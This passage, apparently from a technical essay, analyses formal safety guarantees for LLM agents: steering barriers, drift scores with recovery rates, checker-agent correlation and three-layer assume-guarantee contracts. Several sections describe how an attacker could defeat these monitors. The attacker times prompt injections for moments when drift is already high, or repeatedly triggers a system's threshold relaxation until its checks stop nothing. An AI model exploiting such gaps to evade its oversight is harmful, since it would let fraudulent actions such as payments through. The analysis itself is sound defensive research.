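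The theorem behind BarrierSteer is also weaker than input-to-state safety. It has no disturbance term, so it gives no gain, and it approximates the model's behaviour over a single step. For a state outside the learned safe region, it guarantees that one correction multiplies the violation by at most e^(−α), where α is the steering strength. At α = 0.01, the setting behind the Qwen figures in the table, the guaranteed reduction is about 1%. Tran, Verma and colleagues state that the method offers no worst-case guarantee, partly because later layers can turn a hidden state that looks safe into unsafe text.

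Neither method would detect a misdirected invoice, because a polite confirmation of a payment to the wrong account is not toxic. A barrier for the email assistant would have to be based on money or permissions. Software can compute such a barrier exactly from the tool call, so an attacker cannot move the boundary by rewording an email.

### A drift score with a recovery rate

Even if violations can't be ruled out, it may be possible to show that they are rare. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes contracts with two kinds of rule. An agent breaches the contract if it breaks a hard rule even once, but it may break a soft rule if it recovers within a set number of turns. The paper also defines a drift score, D, which runs from 0 to 1. By default, 60% of the score reflects how far the agent falls short of its rules, and 40% reflects how much its recent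 actions differ from those in a well-behaved reference session.

They model the score as

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW,

where α is the rate at which drift builds up, γ is the rate at which the contract's recovery mechanism removes it, and W is random noise. In the long run, D varies around an average of α/γ with variance σ²/(2γ), and

P(D > α/γ + η) ≤ exp(−γη²/σ²).

With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.5, the average is 0.4. If σ = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the probability that D exceeds 0.7 at any given time is at most 1.1%.

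An attacker who adds a constant push p raises the average by p/γ, to (α + p)/γ, so the model has the linear form of ISS with gain 1/γ, plus noise. In the example the gain is 2, and a push of 0.4 raises the average from 0.4 to 1.2. The score cannot exceed 1, so the linear model no longer describes the agent under that push. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer γ > α as a design criterion because it keeps the average below 1, but this is a weak requirement when the score can never be higher than 1 anyway. If γ is only slightly larger than α, the model predicts an agent that breaks most of its rules most of the time.

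Random noise is a poor model of an attacker because random pushes partly cancel. Suppose each step multiplies a deviation by 0.8 and then adds either 0.1 or −0.1, with equal probability. The long-run standard deviation is 0.17, but an attacker who always adds 0.1 drives the deviation to 0.5. If the factor is 0.99 instead of 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.71 and the attacker's deviation approaches 10. Treating an attacker as noise therefore causes the largest error for agents that recover slowly.

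An attacker can also choose when to send an injection. In the example with an average of 0.4, an injection that raises D by 0.2 takes it past 0.7 whenever D is already above 0.5. Under the model, this happens 16% of the time, so an attacker who sends the same message every day will soon send it when D is high enough.

The text can also change the recovery rate. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) warns about systems that recover by relaxing their own thresholds after a violation. An adversary can trigger this mechanism repeatedly until the thresholds no longer stop anything. If an attack halves γ from 0.5 to 0.25, the average drift doubles to 0.8 without any further push.

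Averages also hide violations that cannot be undone. If the assistant breaks one of 20 equally weighted rules by paying a stranger, the rule-breaking part of its drift score rises by only 0.03, and the score may return to normal on the next turn. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* stresses that a person can later approve a payment that the software wrongly blocked, but cannot recall a fraudulent payment that has settled. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore distinguish denying an action before it happens, which protects the money, from withholding its result afterwards, which does not.

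### Which probability?

Bhardwaj and colleagues limit their reliability certificates to a stated mix of tasks, and to the model versions and the arrangement of agents in the test. An attacker changes the mix of tasks. A bound that survives this would have to be

P(violation | injected text) ≤ p for every text the attacker could write.

The only randomness left to average over is the agent's own, such as its sampling of tokens. A bound on the probability of a violation is still a worst-case claim about the language model, so it is not much easier to prove than a bound that holds with certainty.

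Adding a second agent as a checker may help less than expected. If two agents each fail on 10% of tasks and their failures are independent, both fail on 1%. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested for independence by running two copies of one model on 6,000 tasks. When at least one copy failed, both failed 90% of the time. With that much overlap, two agents that each fail on 10% of tasks would both fail on about 9.5%. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association significantly, but using one from a different vendor made no significant further difference. These were ordinary tasks, and hostile text written to fool one model could make failures coincide even more often.

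### Guarantees that weaken in proportion

Every guarantee so far rests on assumptions, and an attacker has a reason to break them. The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) argues for three separate layers of checks. One compares the agent's plan with the user's intent and the applicable policies, another checks that the agent may act under current conditions, and a third controls execution. If each layer keeps its guarantee with probability 0.99, all three do so with probability at least 0.97, even if their failures are correlated.

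In classical reasoning of this kind, a guarantee says nothing once its assumption fails, however small the failure. Bensalem and colleagues propose robust contracts instead, in which

loss of guarantee ≤ K × violation of the assumption

for some constant K. This is stricter than an ISS gain, which need not be proportional.

They describe proving such a theorem for LLM agents as an open problem. It requires a measure of distance between behaviours, and nobody has one for the meanings that language models handle. Existing certificates for changed tokens do not provide one, because they measure the change in the text, not in the resulting plan.

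Proportional guarantees are already possible where we can count violations and put a monetary value on their consequences. For example, if the assumption is that none of the assistant's emails is forged, the £50 limit makes K £50 per forged email. With a majority vote, the loss is not proportional to the number of violations. It is zero while they stay within the vote's margin, but may be the entire payment once they exceed it. We have no comparable way to count violations of an assumption such as "the summary is faithful to the email".
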